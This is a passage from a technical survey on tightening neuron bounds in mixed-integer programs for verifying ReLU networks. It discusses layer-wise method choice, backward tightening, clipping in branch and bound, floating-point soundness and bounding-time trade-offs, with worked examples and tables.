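| Problem | Linear programs (s) | Integer programs (s) | Share the linear programs must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 60, one step | 0.31 | 0.26 | cannot pay |
| Six layers of 10, one step | 0.67 | 5.47 | 12% |
| Six layers of 10, four steps | 9.36 | 1,126 | 0.8% |

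The rule assumes that all neurons take about the same amount of computation, and it doesn't account for how tighter bounds help the next stage. Still, it suggests that a middle stage is hard to justify in shallow networks but nearly essential in deep ones.

Solving a separate linear program first saves little more than the overhead of starting an integer program, because branch and bound begins by solving the linear relaxation. This assumes that the solver stops as soon as its bound crosses zero.

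Another option is to run the slower method on only some of the remaining neurons. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, starts from a fast approximation, then refines some neurons with integer programs and others with linear ones, using a heuristic to choose them. Their system, RefineZono, verified images on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons in 14 minutes, while a competing method had not finished after several days. Huang and colleagues instead vary the encoding, starting with a relaxation equivalent to a linear program and refining it for selected neurons, layer by layer.

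*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies this selection to inequalities that link several neurons. In the example network, one such inequality, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, proves that q is off without any binary variable. Computing these inequalities for every neuron takes too long in large networks, so the method uses a heuristic to pick a small subset of neurons and uses ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) also tightens only selected quantities, during the search. When a linear program proves a neuron stable at a node, the verifier replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation with the exact equation at that node and stores the proof.

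### Early layers or deep layers first?

Researchers disagree about where in the network to use the strongest methods. Badilla and colleagues suggest very crude bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle layers and integer programs for the deepest. In their digit classifiers, the relative gap between the bounds from linear and integer programs grew exponentially from layer to layer, so integer programs could improve the early bounds only slightly. Sosnin and Tsay give the opposite example, with tighter methods in the early layers and faster ones in later layers. Neither group tested its suggestion.

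If the integer programs in the deep layers finish, their bounds are exact even when the earlier bounds are loose, and the loose bounds only increase the solving time. Badilla and colleagues allowed an hour per bound, which makes finishing more likely. If the deep layers use linear programs, or integer programs with a short time limit, every loose bound in an early layer makes the later ones looser.

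The available evidence supports prioritizing tight bounds on early layers when time is short. Liao and colleagues found that tighter bounds on the second layer carry over to the third. They keep fewer binary variables in deeper layers so that tightening takes about the same time for each hidden layer. In a convolutional network, they keep 200 binary variables for the second layer, none for the third and at least 45 for the output.

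Progressive tightening chooses a method for each neuron rather than for each layer. It tends to use the slow methods on more of the neurons in deeper layers, because interval arithmetic is enough for fewer of them. Without a time limit, most of the effort may therefore go into the layers where each solve takes longest.

### Time limits and current defaults

A time limit keeps one difficult neuron from delaying the others. Liao and colleagues adjust the limit for each neuron based on how much its bounds have improved and whether it could still become stable. They also use up to three extra binary variables for a neuron, but only if the estimated improvement exceeds a small threshold.

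ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, starts with fast approximations and can refine them with linear and integer programs, each limited to one second by default. Its developers recommend ten seconds for refining individual neurons in fully connected networks, and an integer encoding of only the last one or two layers in convolutional networks. They warn that results depend on processor speed, since a faster machine gets further within the time limit. *β-CROWN* also reports that integer programs for individual neurons are quite helpful in small fully connected networks, and combines them with α-CROWN before branching.

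MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues released, now goes further than the two stages used in the original experiments. By default, it tightens bounds with integer programs, with a limit of 20 seconds per solve for Gurobi and HiGHS, according to its *Single Image* page. If two solves for each of the 121 unstable neurons in the ablation's network ran to that limit, bounding alone would take 81 minutes per image. Users can choose linear programs or interval arithmetic instead.

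According to MIPVerify's *Core Operations* page, the tool computes a lower bound only if the upper bound is positive, and stops early once a bound determines the pre-activation's sign. If a solve runs out of time, the tool keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the best bound proved so far. If the solver fails in some other way, the tool issues a warning and uses the interval bound.

Unless the user specifies a set of allowed changes, MIPVerify searches all inputs, so the bounds have to cover the full domain. A user who only wants to check a small box should specify it before the tool computes the bounds.

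## Can the property being checked tighten the bounds as well?

The methods described so far bound a neuron over the whole input domain, but many questions concern only some of those inputs. A verifier looks for inputs that the network misclassifies. An optimizer that already has a good solution needs only inputs that give a better one. When the network is part of a larger model, its output may have to stay below a limit or equal a fixed value. We can add any such condition to every bounding problem, so that the bounds have to hold only for inputs that meet it. Using a condition on the output to tighten the bounds of earlier neurons is called backward tightening.

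The condition makes the bounding problems larger, because they must now include the layers after the neuron to connect it to the output. Sample inputs can still show that a bound is already as tight as possible, but only if they meet the condition.

### Can y reach 1?

Suppose exact bounds have shown that p and q are always off in the example network. Then y = max(0, r). a1, a2 and r each range from −2 to 2, so each needs a binary variable. To find out whether y can reach 1, we add y ≥ 1 to every linear program.

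The upper edge of the triangle for r gives y ≤ (r + 2)/2, so y ≥ 1 requires r ≥ 0, and r is stably active. The true minimum of r when y ≥ 1 is 1, because y equals r whenever y is positive. The linear program gives a lower bound of only 0 because the triangle allows y = 1 at r = 0. Once we replace the encoding of r with y = r, the condition y ≥ 1 becomes r ≥ 1.

A second pass can use this stronger inequality. Since r = h1 − h2 and h2 ≥ 0, h1 must be at least 1. The edge h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 then gives a1 ≥ 0, so the first neuron is stably active too.

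The table shows the bounds after each pass, with the neurons taken in the order a1, a2, r and each new encoding used immediately.

| Pass | a1 | a2 | r | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 3 |
| First | [−2, 2] | [−2, 4/3] | [0, 2] | 2 |
| Second | [0, 2] | [−1, 1/2] | [1, 2] | 1 |
| Third | [1, 2] | [−1, 1/2] | [1, 2] | 1 |

After the third pass, all the bounds are exact. The second neuron is active at some inputs with y ≥ 1 and inactive at others, since a2 is 0.5 at (1, 0.5) and −1 at (0, 1).

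A single forward pass would have left two binary variables, because it bounds a1 before r becomes stable. With an output condition, the bounds of later neurons affect the bounding problems for earlier neurons, so further passes can help. In this example, a single pass from the output towards the inputs would have stabilized both neurons.

### What such a bound proves

The bound r ≥ 1 holds only for inputs with y ≥ 1. If someone reused it to minimize y, the solver would return 1, although the true minimum is 0.

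Bounds can be reused safely when the new question is narrower. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls a question a refinement of an earlier one if its input and output sets lie inside those of the earlier question. The bounds for y ≥ 1 therefore remain valid for y ≥ 1.5, or for y ≥ 1 on a smaller box inside the original, but not for y ≥ 0.5.

If a bounding problem has no solution, no input meets the condition. In verification, this means that no counterexample exists, and in a search for a better solution, it means that the best one found so far is optimal.

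This can happen even when the relaxation of the main program does not settle the question. Suppose we have only the bounds from linear programs, so p is off and q lies in [−2.5, 0.5]. The root bound on y is then 7/3, which leaves open whether y can reach 2.2. The relaxation gives y ≤ 2h1/3 − h2/3 + 1, so y ≥ 2.2 requires 2h1 − h2 ≥ 3.6. Since h1 is at most 2, h2 is at most 0.4. Hence h1 + h2 ≤ 2.4 and q ≤ −0.1, so q is off whenever y ≥ 2.2. With q off, y is at most 2, so the next linear program has no solution. This proves without branching that y never reaches 2.2, although forward linear programs could not show that q was off.

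A bounding problem that keeps all the binary variables and includes the output condition encodes the full verification question. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. For a yes-or-no question about a single network, solving the first such problem gives the answer, given enough time. Exact backward tightening therefore makes more sense for a network inside a larger model, where each bounding problem is smaller than the main one.

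### Six procedures and a test on random networks

Grimstad and Andersson were the first to study bound tightening for this encoding with limits on the output. They compared six procedures that differ in which layers they include and which binary variables they relax. In the procedures' names, RR stands for ReLU relaxation, LR for layer relaxation and LRR for both.

They tested the procedures on the ten random three-input networks from the section on linear programs, whose real outputs all lie in [−1, 1]. They narrowed the allowed output range in steps from [−1, 1] to the single value 0. The last three columns give the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds and how much the narrower output range reduced it.

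| Procedure | Layers included | Binary variables | Output in [−1, 1] | Output 0 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRR (interval arithmetic) | previous layer | relaxed | 3.656 | 3.656 | 0% |
| RR (linear programs) | all | relaxed | 2.250 | 2.249 | 0.1% |
| ITER-RR (RR repeated) | all | relaxed | 1.942 | 1.914 | 1.4% |
| LR | up to the neuron | kept | 1.257 | 1.257 | 0% |
| SEMI-RR | all | kept in earlier layers only | 1.257 | 1.240 | 1.3% |
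| NO-R | all | kept | 1.257 | 0.951 | 24% |

LRR and LR cannot use the output limit because they leave out the layers that lead to it. SEMI-RR includes those layers but lost almost all of the benefit because it relaxes them. Only NO-R, which relaxes nothing, gained much from fixing the output. It was also the only procedure that slowed down as the range narrowed.

### Why little information flows back

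Grimstad and Andersson explain this weakness with a calculation for one neuron. Suppose its pre-activation is a sum of n terms, and term i can vary over an interval of width Wi. Forward tightening is simple, because lowering the upper limit of any term lowers the upper limit of the sum by the same amount.

In the other direction, suppose we raise the lower limit of the sum by Δ. Term j can stay at its minimum as long as the other terms can make up the difference, so its bound improves only if

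Δ > (sum of Wi over all i other than j)

If all n terms have the same width, Δ has to exceed 1 − 1/n of the sum's total width, which is half for two terms and 99% for a hundred.

In the example network, the range of r has width 4, and h1 and h2 each contribute 2. The condition r ≥ 0 raises the lower limit of r by 2, which equals the threshold of half the width, so it doesn't tighten the bounds on h1. The condition r ≥ 1 raises the limit by 3, which is 1 above the threshold, so h1 must be at least 1.

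Grimstad and Andersson therefore recommend going through the layers from input to output even when the output has limits. But the calculation treats the terms as independent, so it does not restrict what an exact program can find. It also gives less reason for pessimism if one term varies much more than the others.

The gain was much larger in their oil production problem. Two of its networks predict the pressure at the top of a riser, a pipe from the seabed to the platform, and this pressure has to equal a fixed value. For the deeper pair, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the average distance between bounds was 2.45 with LR and 0.66 with NO-R. The share of neurons proved always off was 4% with LR and 11% with NO-R. Both procedures keep the binary variables of earlier layers, so most of this difference probably comes from the output condition, although LR had a limit of 60 seconds per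 problem.

### Output conditions in bound propagation

Relaxed methods can use an output condition to tighten bounds further if they repeat the passes. DeepSRGR, the method in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020), tightens the neurons' bounds within the region of the relaxation that violates the property, and repeats this until the region is empty. In tests on digit classifiers, ruling out a region took about three rounds or fewer on average.

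DeepSRGR uses a linear programming solver, which is slow on large networks. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) does the same kind of tightening by bound propagation on a graphics processor. Its method, INVPROP, adds one multiplier γ ≥ 0 for each output inequality and tunes it together with the slopes of α-CROWN. When every γ is zero, INVPROP reduces to ordinary α-CROWN. Each round starts near the output and moves towards the inputs.

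Kotha and colleagues compared the methods on four digit classifiers, with 50 images for each. DeepSRGR verified 133 of the 200 images, α,β-CROWN verified 149, and α,β-CROWN with INVPROP verified 154. Average times per network ranged from 781 to 8,960 seconds for DeepSRGR and from 1 to 9 seconds for INVPROP. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 48 of 116 difficult cases, and adding INVPROP to the last two hidden layers raised this to 54.

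The gain was far larger on a control problem where the task is to find the starting states that lead into an obstacle ten steps later. Repeated passes narrowed the hidden neurons' bounds by about two orders of magnitude. The region that INVPROP computed was 1.46 times as large as the true one, compared with 4,021 times for an earlier method based on linear programs. This probably differs from Grimstad and Andersson's result for relaxed methods because the condition of reaching the obstacle excludes nearly all of a large input domain, and because the controller's layers are narrow. With at most 12 neurons per layer, the threshold for backward tightening is lower than in a wide network.

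Kotha and colleagues note that the computation needed to apply the condition in every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for forward verification. They suggest using it only in layers near the output.

### Tightening again after a branch

Branch and bound also adds conditions that can tighten the bounds. If the solver turns off the first neuron of the example network, h1 is 0 and h2 still lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic then gives p ≤ −1.5, q ≤ −0.5 and r ≤ 0, so all three neurons are off and y is 0 throughout this branch. With the original interval bounds, the relaxation would still allow y = 1 there.

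Recomputing every bound at every node takes too long in a large network. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, verifiers usually keep the hidden bounds from the start of the search and improve only the output bound. Their own method turns the branch and output conditions into linear inequalities on the inputs, and uses these in two ways:

- relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons on the smaller box
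- complete clipping optimizes the bounds of selected neurons directly under the inequalities

In the example, suppose we know that y ≥ 1 makes r and the first neuron active. Then y = x1 + x2 − h2. Since h2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so x1 ≥ 0. Since h2 ≥ x1 − x2, 2·x2 is at least 1, so x2 ≥ 1/2. On the smaller box, plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a2, −1 to 1/2.

Zhou and colleagues report that for one network a full propagation took 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored bounds took 0.3 seconds. The next table shows how many subproblems (in millions) the search needed on three benchmarks that split the input domain. The relaxed version also clips after each split, so both halves benefit.

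| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 | 2.6 (150 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 | 2.3 (1,166 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping needed the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, but it took longer than relaxed clipping on two of them. On the last benchmark, it removed only 7% more subproblems and more than doubled the time.

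*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) also shrinks the input set until it contains only inputs that might be unsafe. If nothing remains, the network is safe. This reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on the aircraft benchmark and from 4,402 to 1,529 on a set of sentence classifiers. Individual iterations became slower, but the longest aircraft run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

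A bound from a parent node remains valid in its branches, so a verifier should keep it whenever a branch's new bound is looser. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes x + max(0, y − x), the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. They cut the input domain along y = x, which makes the ReLU stable on both sides. On one side, propagation in rotated coordinates still gives an upper bound of 1.5. Returning to the original coordinates with both neurons recorded as active gives the exact bound of 1. On the aircraft benchmark, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a tool that halves one input's range at a time.

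When a solver splits on whether a neuron is on or off, a bound from one branch may fail in the other, but the looser of the two branches' bounds holds for the whole problem. For example, if another neuron's upper bound is −1 in the first branch and −0.2 in the second, then −0.2 is valid everywhere. In solvers, this is called probing. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, get such bounds as a by-product of trying out possible splits, and use them to fix neurons as on or off in the verifier Marabou.

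One level of probing is not always enough. In the example network, proving that q is off requires splitting both first-layer neurons. Davis and colleagues look two levels ahead, but only near the top of the search tree because each trial takes time. They solved up to 57% more problems, though much of that gain may come from choosing better splits.

### What integer programming solvers already do

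Grimstad and Andersson tighten the bounds once before the search and leave further tightening to the solver. Before and during the search, solvers use each linear constraint to derive bounds on one variable from the bounds on the others, and they round the bounds of binary variables.

This answers much of the first question in this section. From y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 2z, the solver gets z ≥ 1/2 for the neuron r, and since z is binary, z = 1. The encoding then gives r ≥ 1, hence h1 ≥ 1. The same rounding turns the first neuron on and gives a1 ≥ 1. The solver finds r ≥ 1 immediately, without a linear program, while the first pass of linear programs did not find it. But the solver's bounds on a2 are looser, at −1 and 1. In wide layers, this constraint-by-constraint method is limited by the threshold that Grimstad and Andersson calculated.

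Some solvers also run OBBT themselves. A presentation by Gurobi (2023) lists OBBT and automatic detection of neural networks among the improvements in version 10 for models that contain trained predictors. Gurobi's manual page *OBBT* describes the default as a rather moderate automatic setting, which users can raise to an aggressive level or turn off.

The reusable inequalities that SCIP derives from its bounding problems can also depend on the output condition. In the question about 2.2, the same steps give q ≤ 6.5 − 3t for any required output t, so the upper bound on q tightens as t rises. *Three Enhancements for Optimization-Based Bound Tightening* reports that OBBT with such inequalities and other improvements gives an average speedup of 17% to 19% on hard problems from a general library of nonlinear integer programs.

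## When can a computed bound be trusted?

The bounds of the example network are short decimals that a reader can check by hand. For a trained network, a computer calculates the bounds with millions of rounded operations, often using a solver that satisfies constraints only approximately. An error in the seventh decimal place rarely matters when a bound is far from zero, but it can reverse the sign of a bound near zero and make a neuron that switches between active and inactive look stable.

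Suppose we add a neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1.99999 to the example network. Since h1 + h2 reaches 2 along the edge x1 = 1 of the input box, the true maximum is 0.00001, and the neuron is on only in a thin strip beside that edge. If the computed upper bound is too low by 0.00002, the neuron appears to be always off. The damage depends on how we fix it:

- If we set z = 0 and keep the inequality h ≥ a, the program excludes the whole strip, including the input (1, 1), where y is largest. If the question also requires x1 = 1, no input remains, and a verifier would take this as proof that no counterexample exists.
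- If we delete the neuron, all inputs remain, but the network is slightly different. A weight of 100,000 in the next layer would turn the missing 0.00001 into an error of 1.

### Rounding outward

Interval arithmetic uses no solver, so its only errors come from rounding. Double precision stores about 16 significant digits, and the relative error of one operation is at most 1.1 × 10^−16. But rounding can make a sum badly wrong when large terms cancel. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) gives the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which a computer working from left to right evaluates as 0 instead of 2020.

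Rounding can make a computed upper bound too low. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, consider the sum 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 − 1.00, added from left to right. The exact result is 0.008, but rounding to the nearest number drops each 0.004, so the computed bound is 0 and the neuron appears to be always off.

Rounding every operation outward, up for upper bounds and down for lower bounds, fixes this. The running total is then 1.01, 1.02 and finally 0.02, which is two and a half times the true value but a valid bound. Processors support both rounding directions, and interval arithmetic packages use them automatically.

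We can also compute the sum in the ordinary way and then widen the interval by the largest possible error. For n products, this error is at most about n times the format's relative error, multiplied by the sum of the products' absolute values. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a rigorous version of this estimate. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, n times the relative error is about 9 × 10^−14 in double precision and 5 × 10^−5 in single precision, a 32-bit format common in neural networks. Bounds computed in double precision therefore need very little widening.

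### Solver tolerances

A linear programming solver adds a second kind of error. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10^−6 and treats a variable within 10^−5 of an integer as an integer. These tolerances are absolute, so they stay the same whether a pre-activation ranges over 2 units or 2 million.

When we maximize a pre-activation, slightly violated constraints tend to make the result too high, which is safe. The optimality tolerance, also 10^−6, is more dangerous because it lets the solver stop while a variable could still improve the objective by 10^−6 per unit of change. If that variable can move another million units, the reported maximum may be too low by 1.

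Because of tolerances, a solver can also report that a program has a solution when it has none. Gurobi gives the example of the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^−10, which contradict each other. Since x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, the solver may report the program as either feasible or infeasible.

Scaling can have the same effect, even though it leaves the program equivalent in exact arithmetic. Gurobi tested this on a general linear program by multiplying or dividing the variables by random factors. With factors of up to 10^7, the solver still returned the right optimum, but with a warning that its solution violated a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10^8, it reported that the program was infeasible or unbounded. Verification treats infeasibility as proof that no counterexample exists, so a false report of infeasibility makes the proof invalid.

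Stricter tolerances do not solve the problem. AIMMS's *Integrality* warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the integrality or feasibility tolerance is too small.

### Reading the wrong number

When a solver stops early on a bounding problem, the number to use is the limit it has proved (the dual bound), not the value of the best solution found. Gurobi's *Model Attributes* lists the dual bound as ObjBound and the best solution's value as ObjVal, and a script can easily read the wrong one.

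Suppose the solver is maximizing r in the example network and has so far found only the input (0, 0), where r = 0. ObjVal is then 0 and ObjBound is 2. A script that reads ObjVal sets u = 0 and fixes the neuron off. Since p and q are always off too, the main program reports a maximum of 0 for y instead of 2.

This mistake can cause an error as large as the neuron's whole range, and it is unrelated to rounding. It is easy to miss in testing because the two numbers nearly agree whenever the solver finishes.

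### A bound that survives an inaccurate solver

ObjBound is itself a floating-point result. For a linear program, we can turn the solver's approximate answer into a rigorous bound with a short calculation. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues credit this calculation to a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina.

Suppose we want to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with every variable in x between finite limits. Take any vector λ of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. Adding and subtracting λ·(Ax) gives

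c·x = λ·(Ax) + (c − Aᵀλ)·x

Since Ax ≥ b and λ ≥ 0, the first term is at least b·λ. The second term is at least its minimum over the box. Therefore

c·x ≥ b·λ + minimum over the box of (c − Aᵀλ)·x

We can compute the minimum without a solver because it is the interval lower bound of a weighted sum. The multipliers do not have to be optimal, so we can use the solver's approximate dual values and set any negative ones to zero. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding accounts for the rounding errors in evaluating the formula.

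To bound h1 + h2 from above in the example network, we minimize −h1 − h2. The two upper edges of the triangles, written as "at least" constraints, are:

- −h1 + x1/2 + x2/2 ≥ −1
- −h2 + x1/2 − x2/2 ≥ −1

The optimal multipliers are 1 and 1, which give h1 + h2 ≤ 3. Suppose an inaccurate solver returns 0.99 and 1 instead. Then b·λ = −1.99, and the remaining terms are:

| Variable | Coefficient in c − Aᵀλ | Limits | Smallest contribution |
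|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −0.01 | [0, 2] | −0.02 |
| h2 | 0 | [0, 2] | 0 |
| x1 | −0.995 | [−1, 1] | −0.995 |
| x2 | 0.005 | [−1, 1] | −0.005 |

The total is −3.01, so h1 + h2 ≤ 3.01. This bound is slightly looser than the optimum but valid, and it still proves that p is always off. Ignoring the leftover coefficient of h1 would have given 2.99, which is below the linear program's true maximum.

Steffy and Wolter prove in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* that the repair loosens the bound by the error in each coefficient times the corresponding variable limit. With an upper limit of 1,000 on h1 instead of 2, the same solver error would give h1 + h2 ≤ 12.99. The repair fails if a variable with a leftover coefficient has no finite limit on the relevant side. In their collection of 59 general integer programs, 31 lacked some variable limits. A neural network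 on a bounded domain doesn't have this problem, since interval arithmetic supplies limits for every neuron. Those limits need outward rounding too, because they must be valid.

The repair is easy to implement incorrectly. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in two of the formulas published in 2004 after their software produced contradictory results. On a small problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the faulty version gave an invalid lower bound of about −3,023, while the corrected version gave −18,963. They recommend evaluating the simple formula directly with interval arithmetic. Solvers also use different sign conventions for dual values. With the formula above, a wrong sign only loosens the bound, because the multiplier becomes zero.

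Bound propagation produces multipliers of the same kind without a solver, so outward rounding is all it needs.

Bounds from integer programs are harder to make safe. Branch and bound needs a safe bound for every node it discards, and the weakest of these is the bound for the whole problem. It also has to prove that the nodes it discards as infeasible have no solutions. The same formula can do this if we set c to zero, because the objective is then 0 everywhere and a lower bound above 0 proves that no point satisfies the constraints.

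A user who sees only the final ObjBound cannot run these checks, so the solver has to run them during the search. The solver can also solve every linear program in exact fractions, but Steffy and Wolter describe this as much slower. They tested several safe bounds inside an exact version of the solver SCIP. One works without finite limits on the variables and could be used on 57 of the 59 problems.

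With an ordinary solver, a practical safeguard is to move every bound outward by a margin such as 10^−5 before testing its sign. This covers most small errors but does not guarantee that the bounds are valid, because no fixed margin is large enough for every network.

### Leakage through large constants

Even perfectly valid bounds can cause errors in the main program if they are very loose. With Gurobi's default tolerance, z = 0.00001 counts as 0. The inequality h ≤ u·z then allows a neuron that is supposedly off to have a positive output:

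| Upper bound u | Output allowed when z = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 |
| 10^10 | 100,000 |

The last row is realistic for interval bounds in very deep networks, such as those of Lastrucci and colleagues.

A loose lower bound can also cause errors. If l = −100,000 and z = 0.99999, the neuron counts as on, but the constraint h ≤ a − l(1 − z) allows an output of a + 1 instead of a. With loose bounds, the encoding is therefore exact only if the binary variables are exactly 0 or 1.

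Leakage adds false solutions but does not remove real ones, so a verifier may report a counterexample that doesn't exist, and an optimizer may overestimate the best output. Running the network on the solver's input exposes both errors but doesn't give the correct answer. In a bounding problem, leakage only makes the new bound looser.

The best remedy is to tighten u and l. Tjeng and colleagues list better numerical conditioning among the benefits of their tight formulation. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* gives similar advice for a small integer program with a single feasible point, which most solvers miss when the variables have large upper bounds.

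Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a setting intended to reduce leakage. Lowering the integrality tolerance also helps but, according to Gurobi, cannot eliminate leakage. Indicator constraints may give more accurate solutions when tighter bounds are unavailable, but they often increase solve time.

### What current tools guarantee

A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its sums. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore tests tools that check the floating-point code itself.

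*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that floating-point error can invalidate robustness results for trained image classifiers. For some images that MIPVerify declared robust, standard software gave a different label to another image within the allowed change. Processors and software libraries add up the same numbers in different ways, so the counterexamples had to be found separately for each implementation. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks with very large weights for which MIPVerify missed the counterexamples, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

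Such failures seem to be rare in ordinary networks. Murray tested a different kind of certifier, which is proved correct for real arithmetic, on three normally trained image classifiers. A search around the certified test images found no counterexamples at the usual perturbation sizes. After Murray altered the digit classifier to amplify rounding errors, 24 of its 9,549 certified images had counterexamples. The altered network was almost as accurate as the original, so a user could not have detected the problem from its accuracy. A safety margin may therefore be enough for a network that the user trained, but not for one from an untrusted source. Jia and Rinard likewise argue that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning cannot protect against a malicious network.

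Most current verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also describe a significant gap between the soundness of verifiers in theory and in their implementations.

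Some tools do account for rounding errors. PyRAT rounds its interval calculations safely, and ERAN also covers rounding in the network itself. FMIPVerify covers rounding in the network using mixed-integer programming, but its published tests used images of only 7 by 7 pixels.

Accounting for rounding can make a verifier much less useful. The table shows Murray's results for GPUPoly, the part of ERAN that runs on graphics processors. It gives the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and GPUPoly can verify. The single-precision figures overstate how much GPUPoly can verify, because they allow for less rounding than can occur.

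| Image set | Real arithmetic | Single-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% |

For networks that run in double precision, GPUPoly verified exactly as many images as in real arithmetic.

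Murray's own certifier bounds the total effect of rounding on the output and adds that bound to the lead it requires of the winning class. In single precision, it kept at least 98.3% of its verified accuracy on four of the five networks and 76.6% on the color photographs. The certifier measures how sensitive the whole network is to its input, so it provides no pre-activation bounds. But an integer program could use the same idea by proving that the right class wins by more than the largest possible rounding error, rather than by more than zero.

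Checking the code directly avoids the gap between the network and its mathematical model, but does not yet scale. Of the 912 problems in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the verifier ESBMC in its basic configuration solved 162, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but gave wrong answers on 121.

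## How much time should be spent on bounds before solving?

Even a fully reliable bound may take longer to compute than it saves when solving the main problem. Integer programs give the tightest bounds but usually take the longest to solve. Whether they are worth the time depends on how much the bounds speed up the main problem and how often they are reused.

### Counting the total time

Suppose someone has N questions about one network over one input domain. Bounds that hold for every input in the domain hold whatever the objective is, so one set of bounds serves all N questions. If B is the bounding time and S is the average solve time per question, then

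total time = B + N·S

Now compare a quick bounding method, with times B1 and S1, with a slower one that gives tighter bounds, with times B2 and S2. The totals are equal when B1 + N·S1 = B2 + N·S2, so the break-even number of questions is

N = (B2 − B1)/(S1 − S2)

With more questions than this, the slower bounding method takes less total time. If the result is below 1, it saves time from the first question. If S2 is at least as large as S1, it never saves time.

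For the example network, we can count linear programs instead of seconds, because each branch-and-bound node requires solving one. After filtering with sample inputs, the LP bounds need only one linear program. The exact bounds need only one integer program, which maximizes h1 + h2 and takes five nodes.

| Bounds | Bounding | Each question | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
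| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Linear programs | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Exact | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If every question is as hard as maximizing y, exact bounds match LP bounds at the second question and beat them from the third on. Without the shortcuts, solving all ten linear programs instead of one would bring the total to 10 + 3N, which beats interval bounds only from the sixth question on.

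The number of queries that can share the same bounds, N, varies a lot between applications. A classifier with ten labels needs up to nine queries per image, one for each wrong label, but the next image has a different input box and needs new bounds. In Tjeng and colleagues' ablation, reusing bounds for all images was not worthwhile. A surrogate model usually keeps the same domain throughout its use, so a planner who runs it every day may make hundreds of queries with the same bounds.

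Any tightening the solver does by itself belongs to S, because the solver starts over with each question. In their work on region-reduced networks, Plate and colleagues put three networks into a model of aviation fuel production and solved it for 14 scenarios. They left the tightening to Gurobi's aggressive OBBT setting, so Gurobi presumably repeated much of the same work in every scenario.

### Controllers over four time steps

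Sosnin and Tsay's *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* has the best data for this calculation. Its 100 deep controllers each have six hidden layers of 10 neurons, and its 100 wide controllers each have one hidden layer of 60. Each controller steers a system with four state variables. Unrolling the system over four time steps puts four copies of the controller in sequence, so the unrolled deep networks have 24 hidden layers.

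Each problem here is to find how far the state can move in a given direction after four steps. The answer gives one face of a polytope that encloses all reachable states. The polytope needs several faces, and the problems for all of them share one input domain, so this is a good case for reusing bounds.

The table shows average times in seconds for the deep controllers, and totals calculated from those averages. "Stronger encoding" means the partition-based formulation with four groups of inputs per neuron.

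| Bounds | Bounding | Solving | Total, 1 question | Total, 3 questions | Total, 10 questions | Solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 996 | 2,989 | 9,963 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 637 | 1,781 | 5,783 | 82 |
| Linear programs | 9 | 423 | 433 | 1,279 | 4,241 | 86 |
| Linear programs, stronger encoding | 85 | 272 | 357 | 900 | 2,801 | 96 |
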